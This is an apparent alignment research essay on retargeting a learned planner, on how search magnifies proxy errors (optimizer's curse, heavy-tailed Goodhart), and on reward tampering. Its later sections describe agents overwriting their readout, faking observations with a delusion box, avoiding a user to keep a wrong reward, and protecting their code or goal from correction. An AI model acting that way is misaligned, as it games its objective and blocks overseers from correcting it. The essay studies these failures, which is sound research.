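Wentworth gave his answer about a year and a half after Yudkowsky's comment. He found it obvious that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" internally the way a person does. He saw an argument, though he wasn't confident in it, that "easy for a human to understand" is a natural concept for predicting people, even for a nonhuman mind. But an AI could have the same concept and still use it very differently from people, so intuitions drawn from human minds are a poor guide.

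Retargeting deliberately changes how the AI uses a concept, but the concept's accuracy comes from its earlier use in prediction. For example, a variable for what people find easy to understand stays accurate because the AI uses it to predict data about people. If that variable became the goal, the AI would have to use it to judge futures in which people live differently from those in the data, perhaps because of the plan itself. Engineers would also have to avoid mistakenly choosing a measure of what the AI itself finds hard to understand, since predicting people does nothing to make that measure match human understanding.

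The two men agree on more than the post suggests. Yudkowsky thought most of their remaining disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI in any intended direction, even when a good translation of the target exists. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and gave retargeting the search as an example of the kind of technique he hopes for. In the 2025 update of *The Plan*, he proposes to test his theory by checking its mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. Success would support the theory for concepts like "diamond", where Yudkowsky already expects some overlap, but would be much weaker evidence about reflective concepts.

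### When better prediction needs different concepts

A commenter under the 2024 post rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, arguing that a system with much lower prediction error than humans has to use different concepts, and that at a low enough error every workable set of concepts is very different from the human one. On this view, powerful AIs may well converge, but on concepts that people don't share. The commenter gives the analogy of a four-year-old who blames bad government on the number of Evil people in it and wants to replace them with Good people. An adult can follow this thinking and still find it useless for understanding politics. Another participant compared a nineteenth-century doctor, who sorts symptoms loosely into diseases, with an AI that has a detailed model of the immune system.

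But better theories often refine old concepts without discarding them. Chemistry changed what people know about diamonds, and the word still refers to nearly the same stones. Physicists still solve everyday mechanics problems without relativity. A former MIRI researcher recalled that Yudkowsky used to be optimistic about this, because the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable and "you don't forget how to ride a bike". Someone replied that he might be optimistic about carbon but not about kindness. The commenter who raised the objection grants that a powerful AI would model human concepts accurately, and doubts only that engineers could make such a concept its goal. The commenter also marked two steps as missing from the argument that goals framed in alien concepts would lead to outcomes without value for people. As it stands, the argument gives a stronger reason to expect an AI's best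 concepts to drift away from human ones than to expect the human ones to disappear.

Concepts such as love and humour, which a reader of the 2025 plan thought an AI with a different makeup might lack, are a harder case than diamonds. The best reply is that an AI that never laughs, and has no use for humour itself, would still need the concept to predict people who do laugh. *Abstractions are not Natural* mentions the dance honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. People don't dance for nectar, yet researchers learned to read the dance after years of deliberate study. A network that trains on vast amounts of human writing has far more evidence than those researchers had.

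This reply doesn't fully answer the second part of the reader's objection. Even if an AI learned what people now love or find funny, how their values would change as they grew wiser also depends on how their minds work. The participant who expects values to appear as explicit variables thinks a predictor would learn some of this too. As he watches a young cousin grow up, he finds it useful to have some idea of what the cousin will come to value. He can form that idea because he has seen other children become adults. There are no such examples of people who have reflected much longer than anyone has so far, or who live in circumstances that a powerful planner created.

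## How selection by search magnifies small errors

The robot's diamond concept will be wrong about some plans, because no video covers every arrangement of the room. The harm from these errors depends on how they are spread over the possible plans and how many plans the planner compares. Researchers have worked out the effect for several simple patterns of error. With some patterns, a longer search keeps finding better plans, while with others it ends up with plans no better than random ones, or worse.

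### When the error is small on every plan

Let S(p) be the planner's score for plan p, and V(p) what the plan is really worth. In the diamond example, V(p) is 1 if the plan leaves a real diamond in the room and 0 if not. Suppose the score is never off by more than ε, on any plan at all. Let p* be the plan that is truly best and p̂ the plan with the highest score. Then:

1. V(p̂) ≥ S(p̂) − ε, because the score of p̂ is at most ε too high.
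2. S(p̂) ≥ S(p*), because p̂ has the highest score.
3. S(p*) ≥ V(p*) − ε, because the score of p* is at most ε too low.

Combining the three gives V(p̂) ≥ V(p*) − 2ε. If scores are always within 0.05 of the truth, the planner loses at most 0.1 by trusting them. The guarantee is stronger for the diamond because a plan is worth either 0 or 1. If ε is below one half, the top-scoring plan secures the diamond whenever any of the plans does. The number of plans doesn't appear in the bound, so a larger search budget doesn't weaken it.

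Wentworth uses this bound in *The Plan − 2023 Version* to argue that a target can be approximate as long as it is "robustly approximate", which the nail count was not. He adds that when an approximation breaks down in some regime, the world tends to move straight into that regime. A planner moves it there because it searches for high-scoring plans, and a plan whose score is a large overestimate is likely to rank near the top.

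The bound is correct, so the disagreement is over whether a learned concept can satisfy its condition. A single liemond with a score of 0.99 and a true worth of 0 raises ε to at least 0.99. The bound then allows a loss of at least 1.98, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

Wentworth hopes to meet the condition with what he calls a *True Name*. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he defines it as a mathematical formulation of a concept that holds up however hard someone optimizes for it. Suppose engineers want the radio waves that leak from a device to reveal nothing about its internal signals. Requiring zero correlation between the two isn't enough. If the internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the signal was 0. Zero *mutual information* is a stricter requirement.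 Two quantities meet it only if knowing one gives no information about the other, so no analysis of the radio waves could reveal anything about the internal signals.

In the comments, one reader objected that no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth answered with the 2ε bound, under which nearly zero is good enough if the approximation holds everywhere. Another reader pointed out that the engineers might forget an output, such as the device's vibrations. Likewise, an exact formula for a diamond lattice would rule out liemonds, but the robot would still have to forecast where the stone ends up, and could still deceive its own camera. Wentworth expects to recognize a True Name by its reliable relationships with other quantities, as force relates to mass and acceleration. His essay lists human values and corrigibility among the concepts that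 researchers would like to find True Names for.

### One bad plan in ten thousand

Training lowers the average error, but a low average doesn't guarantee a small error on every plan. Suppose a planner scores 9,999 of 10,000 plans exactly right, none of them above 0.9. The remaining plan is worthless but scores 1, so a search for the highest score among all 10,000 would pick it. The average error is only 0.0001, which would look excellent. A test on 1,000 of the plans, chosen at random, would miss the flaw about nine times in ten.

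The planner picks the flawed plan whenever its search includes that plan. If the planner compares N random plans, the chance of this is 1 − 0.9999^N. The concept's accuracy stays the same, but the chance rises from 0.1% for 10 plans to 9.5% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 100,000.

A low average error gives some protection. The error on the chosen plan can't be larger than the sum of the errors on all N plans, and the expected value of that sum is N times the average error. With an average error of 0.0001, the expected error on the chosen plan is at most 0.001 for 10 plans and 0.1 for 1,000. For 100,000 plans the limit is 10, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. The limits for 10 and 1,000 plans are almost the same as the chances in the example, so a single rare flaw does about as much damage as its average error allows. A planner that compares only a handful of plans is fairly safe.

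Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, derive a more general version for *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N answers, a learned *reward model* scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. With N at 64, about half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% of scores. If two reward models differ only in the true quality of the answers in their top fraction δ of scores, the average quality of the chosen answers can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range. A defect in the top ten-thousandth therefore has little effect on that average until N approaches 10,000. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating from a set of tested answers to a larger search, even if quality was still rising at the end of the test.

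The calculation assumes that the planner draws plans at random, and from the same mixture used to measure the average error. Neither is likely for the robot. A planner that improves its score step by step might reach the flawed plan after a few hundred tries, or never reach it if no gradual improvement leads there. Training averaged the error over video frames that contained no liemonds, but a planner that can shape glass and foil might propose a liemond in one of every ten plans.

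### The optimizer's curse

Even small, common errors can mislead a search. Suppose every score contains a modest random error that averages to zero. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest score is still, on average, worth less than its score, because an option is more likely to be picked when its error is positive.

Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum, has three options that are all worth zero. Each option's score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The disappointment is smaller when the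 options really differ in value, and this pattern held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated numbers in 2007.

Plans also differ in true worth. Suppose that worth and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an average plan is worth 0. A plan's score is the sum of the two, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 1,000 plans scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Worth and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is true worth, and the chosen plan is worth about 2.3.

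| Plans compared | Score of the chosen plan | Its true worth | Worth of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

As the search grows, the gap between the chosen plan's score and its worth widens, but its worth also rises. Under these assumptions more search is always better, even though the errors are as large as the real differences between plans and have no upper limit. The 2ε condition is therefore sufficient for a safe search but not necessary.

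*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the usual remedy, which is to shrink each estimate toward what one would have expected before seeing it. In this model that means halving every score, which corrects the planner's expectations but doesn't change its choice, because the scores stay in the same order. Shrinking can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. The robot has little data on fast movements, so it should shrink the score for flicking the diamond much more than the score for carrying it in slowly.

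### Light and heavy tails

The result in the table is good because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. Suppose a plan scores 8 in the model above. It could have a worth of 4 and an error of 4, or a worth of 0 and an error of 8. The first combination is about nine million times more likely (e⁻¹⁶ against e⁻³²), because the probability falls exponentially with the square of the distance from the mean. So a very high score is good evidence of high worth.

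Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³. An error above 8 then occurs in about one in 500 plans. A worth and an error both above 4 occur together in only about one in two million, because the worth still follows the normal distribution. Nearly every plan with a score of 8 is therefore an ordinary plan with a huge error. Statisticians call such a distribution *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and they call the normal distribution *light-tailed*.

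Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. The paper is about training language models on learned rewards, but two of its theorems concern something closer to a planner. These theorems describe how the average worth of all options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the worth and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average falls back to that of a random option. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and the worth has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

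The usual measures of a proxy's quality, such as its correlation with the goal, are little help in telling which case applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculate how selective one can safely be when that correlation is 0.99. If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, choosing from less than about the top 14% can be counterproductive, and picking the best of seven plans is about that selective. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, their formula implies that a correlation of 0.99 keeps the measure informative down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

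When worth has an upper limit, as it does for a single diamond, Gui and colleagues find that the result of best-of-N selection with independent errors depends on the errors' tails. With normal errors, the worth of the selected candidate approaches the best available as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off somewhere between the average and the best. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the average of a random choice, so if a moderate search beats random choice, some finite search budget is best. This decline can start late: in their simulations, worth under one heavy-tailed distribution was still improving at 512 candidates, though in theory it must eventually fall.

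Heavy tails can matter for the robot even though its readout only returns numbers between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to prevent the failure in training, but a planner that picks the highest score uses only the order of the scores. If a readout squeezes an unbounded internal quantity into the range from 0 to 1, the order stays the same, so the planner picks the same plan. The heavy tail of the internal quantity then does the same damage, although the scores no longer look extreme.

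### Errors that depend on the truth

Some of the results above show that more search can keep helping even when random errors have no upper limit. These results assume that an error is as likely on a good plan as on a bad one, which is their least realistic assumption for a learned concept. With liemonds, the large overestimates are all on worthless plans. The error is also a fixed property of the readout, so trying the same trick again gives the same wrong score.

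Kwa and colleagues give an example that shows how much depends on errors being independent of worth. A plan's worth follows the standard normal distribution. Plans with a worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other plans have no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of worth. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from the middling plans, since only those can have a large error. Kwa and colleagues say that the worth of the top scorers tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because among the middling plans a higher worth still makes an extreme score more likely. Their point stands, however, because about one random plan in six is worth more than 1, and further search doesn't raise the worth of the top scorers above that level.

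*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes a case much like diamonds and liemonds. Right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, but right answers score higher on average and wrong answers vary more. Choosing from more answers helps at first, then hurts as the highest-scoring wrong answer overtakes the highest-scoring right one. If the averages differ by D and the standard deviations by d, this happens at roughly exp(D²/2d²) answers. Suppose diamonds' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 1 point higher than liemonds' scores. If the liemonds' standard deviation is 1.25, the crossover comes at about 3,000 plans. If it is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7, so a small increase in how much the liemonds' scores vary cuts the number of plans that can be searched safely by a factor of about 400.

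Selection can also do worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that this happens with normal errors if the error is most variable for options of below-average worth, because the highest scores then come from those options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the independence assumption. If goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the measure still raises the goal, however the two depend on each other. The paper also gives an example in which large errors go with low values of the goal, and there selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster in that example when the tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine whether selection helps or harms.

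Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts and found that the scores of two open reward models mostly looked light-tailed. But earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had found that optimizing hard against a learned reward lowers true quality. Light-tailed errors that were independent of quality would not have this effect, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality.

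Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers to each question. In six combinations, all of which involved writing programs, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. For three of these models, choosing the best of even two answers was worse than taking one at random, and choosing the best of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by between 8 and 17 percentage points. The other 59 combinations showed no such problem, which is encouraging for moderate searches. But a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 would go unnoticed with only 32 answers to each question.

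Detecting the problem also requires knowing the truth. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes using the shape of the score distribution to decide how boldly to select. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of the spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where limiting the search would help, while a measure that used the correct answers predicted it very well. For the robot, someone would have to go into the room and check which high-scoring plans produced a diamond.

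### Proxies that leave something out

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a model without randomness. They described the world as a list of features, assumed that more of each is better, and assumed that limited resources force trade-offs between them. The proxy measures only some of the features. They proved that when an optimizer maximizes the proxy, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest possible value, because any resources used for that feature could go to the measured ones instead. For a robot whose readout responds to glitter and shape, this predicts that the planner would put no resources into making the object hard.

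In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts this theorem but objects to the inference from neglected features to a bad outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make that inference using a condition called Compactness. It requires roughly that, within the available resources, if any feature keeps rising or falling without limit, overall value eventually drops below any given level. Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

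His example has two features, happiness x and beauty y, and value is x + y. Neither feature can be negative, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Value is highest, at about 6.6, when both features are about 3.3. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness gives a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. That is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each, but a gain for someone who started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish harmful proxies from useful ones. It is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a worst possible level, and a proxy can do harm even when value has a lower limit.

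Neth replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. The condition holds when some feature that the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition needs only a ranking of states from worse to better, not an exact measure of value. It is plausible for diamonds, since a room with a soft fake in it is worse than a room with the real stone, however much the fake glitters.

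Neth also lists what the model omits, including uncertainty and strategic interaction, and calls the model "itself only a proxy" for what he wants to understand. Its results cover only the long run, so they don't show how many plans a search has to compare before true value starts to fall, which the models with random errors try to estimate. A learned readout also doesn't fit the model neatly, because the theorem assumes that the proxy keeps rising with every feature it counts and that ignored features always compete for resources. A readout that is already near 1 for an ordinary diamond has little left to gain. In a room with a real diamond in the corridor, fetching it may be the easiest way to get the glitter, and the hardness then takes no extra resources.

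## Whether the goal is the representation or the thing in the world

The calculations about long searches took the planner's score as given and estimated how far it strays from a plan's real worth. But engineers who rewire a search that a network learned for itself may not know which score they have created. They mean the robot to seek states of the room that contain a diamond, but they connected the search to a variable inside the robot, so it might instead seek states in which that variable is high. The two goals lead to the same behaviour in every room like those in the training video, but to different behaviour once the robot can change its own readings.

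### Two rules for scoring a plan

Under the *future-reading rule*, the planner predicts what its diamond readout will return after each plan and picks the plan with the highest predicted reading. The planner is forecasting c′(z), where c′ is the route from the room to the reading as it will be after the plan.

Under the *present-readout rule*, the planner predicts the state that the plan leads to and applies the readout it has today. It maximizes c(ẑ).

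The rules agree on any plan that doesn't tamper with the camera or the files. To show where they differ, the table below uses invented scores for the diamond in the corridor and adds a plan in which the robot overwrites the readout's numbers so that it always returns 1. The present-readout rule has two columns because its score also depends on what the predicted state describes. The robot's world model learned to match the encoder's output for the next camera frame, so it predicts a recording of the room. Another model might predict the room itself, including things the camera can't see.

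| Plan | Future-reading rule | Present readout on the predicted recording | Present readout on the predicted room | Real diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the diamond in slowly | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Overwrite the readout | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | No |
| Tape a photograph over the lens | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 | No |
| Build a liemond | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | No |

Under the future-reading rule, which scores a plan by what the readout will show later, the best available plan is to overwrite the readout. The present-readout rule applies today's readout to the predicted outcome, so overwriting scores almost nothing, because the predicted room has no diamond in it. Putting a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera still beats the honest plan if the planner scores a predicted recording, and loses only if it scores the predicted room. The present-readout rule therefore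 protects the readout, but it protects the camera only when the model keeps track of the room separately from what the camera shows.

The liemond beats the real diamond in every column. Both rules use the same readout, and if that readout classifies foil and glass as a diamond, it makes no difference whether the planner applies it now or later.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies what happens when idealized agents with unlimited computing power can rewrite their own observations. Each agent does this through a *delusion box* that sits between it and the world. At every step, the agent's action includes a small program, and the world's output passes through that program before the agent sees it. At first the program passes everything on unchanged.

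A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of what it observes, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), since the reward can't exceed 1 even if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P is above 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 91% for an agent that already earns 0.9 on average and 67% for one that earns 0.5. Exploration can raise the agent's confidence as high as necessary.

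This agent follows the future-reading rule. The goal-seeking agent in the same paper is closer to the present-readout rule, since it applies a fixed test to its observations and no plan can change the test. It still uses the box whenever faking the right observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. The goal's value halves with each step of delay, so if faking takes one step and reaching the goal takes ten, the agent switches as soon as it gives the box a probability above 1 in 512. The robot's photograph works the same way. Fixing the readout doesn't prevent this if the plan can choose the readout's input.

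A third agent, which scores points for predicting its observations correctly, programs the box to produce observations that are easy to predict. Of the four agents, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it learns little from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems. They also assume the agent has already discovered the box. The results therefore show which behaviour each goal rewards, but not that a trained network would find it.

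They also let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In one special case, where the box can fake the reward and leave all other information intact, the best reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Its reward is already at the maximum, so it only needs to remain able to receive it. A robot that followed the future-reading rule might likewise do more than overwrite its readout, since it would have a reason to keep engineers from restoring the file.

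### Computing the goal from the learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent should first infer a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then compute how good things are from the model's variables. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. When they are out of sight, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about their actual state, although he can only estimate it. Watching a film doesn't affect this, because he knows the film is make-believe and uses it to update a different model. A robot that had taped a photograph over its lens could likewise treat the next frames as information about the photograph.

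Hibbard gives two worked examples. In the first, the world has three yes-or-no variables that change by a fixed rule, except that one of them takes the opposite value on about one step in a hundred. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both of its observations, but then it would lose track of the variables it can see and guess the third less accurately. The agent leaves its observations alone because it predicts, using its model, that overwriting them would lower its score.

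In the second example, the agent must predict a variable that takes a new random value every four steps. An agent that keeps watching is right on three of every four steps, and half the time on the step where the value changes, for an average of 0.875. An agent that permanently overwrites its observation averages 0.5.

These agents need to see because their task is to guess. The diamond robot instead leaves its lens uncovered because a model that tracks the room predicts that the diamond will still be in the corridor after the lens is taped over. This reason applies in fewer cases. Once the diamond is safely on the stand, the present-readout rule gives the robot no reason to cover its lens and little reason to leave it uncovered, unless it expects that the diamond might move. Hibbard similarly notes that an agent in a fully predictable world has no use for further observations once its model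 is accurate. He also says that he has shown his result only by example, not for a general class of agents.

Hibbard's method requires a step that is very close to retargeting. People can't write the goal in terms of the model's variables, because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Instead they write a specification, and an algorithm later looks for a matching structure in the learned model. In the first example the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one variable. Hibbard points out that a specification may fit nothing, or several things. A specification for the diamond is likely to fit several. The robot may have one variable for a diamond in view of the camera and another for a diamond in the room. Engineers who fit a readout to ordinary rooms have no data in which the two differ, so they could aim the search at the camera's view without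 noticing.

A model-based goal also depends on the quality of the model. Hibbard's short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard regards this as a simpler failure than self-deception, and no choice of decision rule prevents it.

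### Protecting the readout, and protecting its mistakes

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) treat the overwritten readout and the taped lens as separate problems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They draw a diagram with arrows for cause and effect and check whether a path leads from the agent's actions, through the part in question, to the agent's score. If no such path exists, the agent can't gain by influencing that part. Under the future-reading rule, a path runs from the action through the future readout to the score. Under the present-readout rule, the future readout doesn't feed into the score, so the direct path disappears.

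In their running example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One tile sets the value of rocks and another the value of diamonds, and stepping on either switches its value between −1 and +1. The values start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent sets both values to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

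Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with the remedy of having the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function. They call it *current-RF optimization*, and it is the present-readout rule in another setting. But it doesn't specify whether the agent plans for changes to its reward function. If the agent takes into account that a changed function would alter its later choices, it has a reason to keep the function as it is. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function would always guide it, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds.

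This matters for retargeting, because Wentworth expects engineers to repeat the edit as the network develops. If they fit the first readout badly, so that it responds to glitter, a planner that followed the present-readout rule and foresaw its own later choices would gain by stopping them from replacing that readout. The future-reading rule would also make the planner protect whatever file gives the highest reading. To get a robot that accepts correction, engineers need the version of the present-readout rule that ignores future changes to the goal. Everitt and colleagues note that training such an agent may be harder because it optimizes a hypothetical situation. Their guarantee also has conditions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the robot's readout and reward it for having a particular one, the robot might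 gain by changing it.

In a second version of the grid, which covers the lens, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera. An ordinary agent fills its view with fakes and walks to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues recommend Hibbard's solution, which is to reward the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what it currently sees. They say this requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent can aim for beliefs that the function misreads, which is the liemond problem applied to beliefs. The observations must also sometimes reveal the truth.

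In the grid, adding a fifth fake clears the lens, so the observations reveal where the real diamonds are. Training a model to predict its observations therefore rewards remembering those locations. If the robot's photograph could never come off, further training would not reward keeping track of the diamond, so even the present-readout rule on the predicted room depends on grounding that tampering can remove.

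### When the model replaces its concepts

"Today's readout" is also harder to keep than it sounds, because the network keeps learning. Everitt and colleagues give a small example in which a model represents 90% confidence in one situation over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A goal defined on those numbers would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

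de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the more general case, in which the agent adopts a different account of what the world consists of. He imagines an agent with the goal of keeping a region at a set temperature, defined through the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal has no definite value for any state.

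De Blanc proposes translating the old goal into the new model. He looks for a map that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value the old goal gives under that distribution. He also looks for a map in the reverse direction, and chooses both so that each model, after translation, matches the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible.

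He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to be at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one, and treated the new middle location as about half the old second location and half the old third. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, which seems correct. But the example is easy because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the goal had been the third of the four locations, the same map would have given full value to the fourth of the five and half value to the middle one. The agent would then have gone to the fourth location instead of the third, without anyone deciding that it should.

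The diamond robot would face this problem if a better model split its old diamond variable into natural stones, laboratory-grown stones and glass with a diamond coating. De Blanc fits his map to predictions, which don't settle whether some of these count as diamonds. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models. Engineers could instead freeze the old encoder and readout and have the planner translate its forecasts back into them. That preserves the old goal exactly, mistakes included, and the planner would then use the better model's forecasts to search for states that the old encoder and readout misjudge.

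Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about what makes a concept in a model refer to anything outside it. He cares about people he will never meet, so his values concern the real world, not his estimate of it. But "people" and "happiness" are variables in his model of the world, and some variables in a person's model refer to nothing. For example, an AI can't make ghosts happy, even if someone values their happiness. The problem is to say which features of the world, or of another mind's model, correspond to the variables in one's own model.

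In his main example, an AI that optimizes the estimate shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when its pictures include mass graves, but those pictures mostly come from news coverage, so the person doesn't notice killings that no one reported. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. The person's judgment corresponds to the robot's readout, and the selection of pictures corresponds to the photograph.

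Retargeting seems to avoid the problem, because the target is a variable in the AI's own model and the planner can use it directly. But engineers still have to match their concept to that variable, and do so again whenever the model changes. Wentworth expects concepts like "tree" to refer to real patterns, and "diamond" should too. But if people's goals are as unsettled as Byrnes says, "what the user intends" may not refer to anything definite, and then a better decision rule wouldn't help.

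### Valuing diamonds or valuing the evaluation

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, drew a related distinction in 2022. He objects to designs in which one part of a system, the actor, looks for plans that another part, the grader, will rate highly. He gives the example of a mother whose child misbehaves at school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing what she would judge to be hard work. A child with the second goal has a reason to find out how to fool her. Likewise, an agent could value diamonds, or it could value a high evaluation from its diamond-grader, and Turner thinks these goals are not even similar.

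The choice between the two decision rules doesn't settle this question. Turner says his objection applies even if the grader is a fixed function that no plan can tamper with, such as how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while. An actor that maximized this rating would still look for the plans most likely to mislead Einstein. A planner that follows the present-readout rule is open to the same objection, because nothing stops it from looking for plans that mislead today's readout. Turner is about 95% confident that people won't train a grader that withstands an actor of comparable intelligence. He makes an exception for trivial graders, such as one that accepts only a single plan people wrote in advance, but an actor using such a grader can't find anything people didn't already know.

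He also argues that mistakes in an agent's values do less harm than mistakes in a grader. A person obsessed with pink diamonds and a person obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but a system that aimed at evaluations of diamonds would not.

Rohin Shah replied that both designs face the same basic risk. In both, people supply information about what is good, and some process turns it into the criterion the AI uses to choose plans. If that process goes slightly wrong, strong selection will favour the wrong thing. Turner's comparison assumes that the mother succeeded in teaching her child to value hard work. Shah asked what happens if she narrowly fails and the child instead values difficult tasks, signs up for harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. With diamonds, people might once reward the system for a plan that produced pictures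 of diamonds because they mistook them for real diamonds. Or they might reinforce the thought of making pretty, transparent rocks, and the system might later fill the universe with quartz. Shah added that a grader doesn't need to be perfect either, only good enough that the actor can't find its errors.

Turner answered that values, unlike a grader's output, are many separate influences on decisions, each active in certain contexts, and that losing or weakening one needn't ruin the result. Another participant thought that in both designs the goal people instil may differ from the one they wanted, and that aiming at evaluations adds a second gap, between the evaluation of a thing and the thing itself. Shah said this depends on how large the gaps are. He also saw an advantage in graders, since a grader can be undecided between diamonds and sapphires and favour a plan that helps people reflect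 on which they want, whereas someone who instils a value must choose what to reward beforehand.

A commenter in this discussion made the disagreement more exact by splitting the grader into a part that predicts a plan's outcome and a part that scores outcomes. An actor might aim for a high score on the actual outcome, which in the robot's case is c(z), or on the predicted outcome, c(ẑ). The first actor has a reason to avoid an overoptimistic forecast because it is a mistake, while the second would find it as good as any other way to get a high score. The flicked diamond would disappoint the first actor and satisfy the second. Both would accept the liemond, because c scores it highly in reality as well as in the forecast.

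For retargeting, this supports Shah on the liemond and Turner on how often such plans would turn up. An agent that values diamonds in Turner's sense can still have the wrong idea of a diamond, but it doesn't set out to find objects it would misjudge. Retargeting assumes a general-purpose search with a single target, which is much closer to the design Turner criticizes than to the many separate influences he prefers. A simple planner can choose only by its forecasts, so it picks the same plan whether it aims for c(z) or c(ẑ). The choices can differ only if the planner can do something about possible errors, such as checking a forecast or avoiding a line of thought likely to mislead it.

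### What an editor could check

Engineers can't identify the rule by watching the robot in ordinary rooms, because every version behaves the same there. They would have to examine what feeds into the score. If they wrote the planner, they can find this in the code. If the network learned the planner, they would need to find the predicted states that the planner compares and change them one at a time.

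The first test follows the paths in the diagrams of Everitt and colleagues. The engineers take a plan the search is considering and change only the predicted contents of the readout's file, leaving the predicted room as it was. If the score moves, the edit has produced something like the future-reading rule. If it doesn't, there is no direct incentive to overwrite the file, at least for plans like the one they tested. Everitt and colleagues warn that a missing path rules out an incentive, but an existing path only makes one possible.

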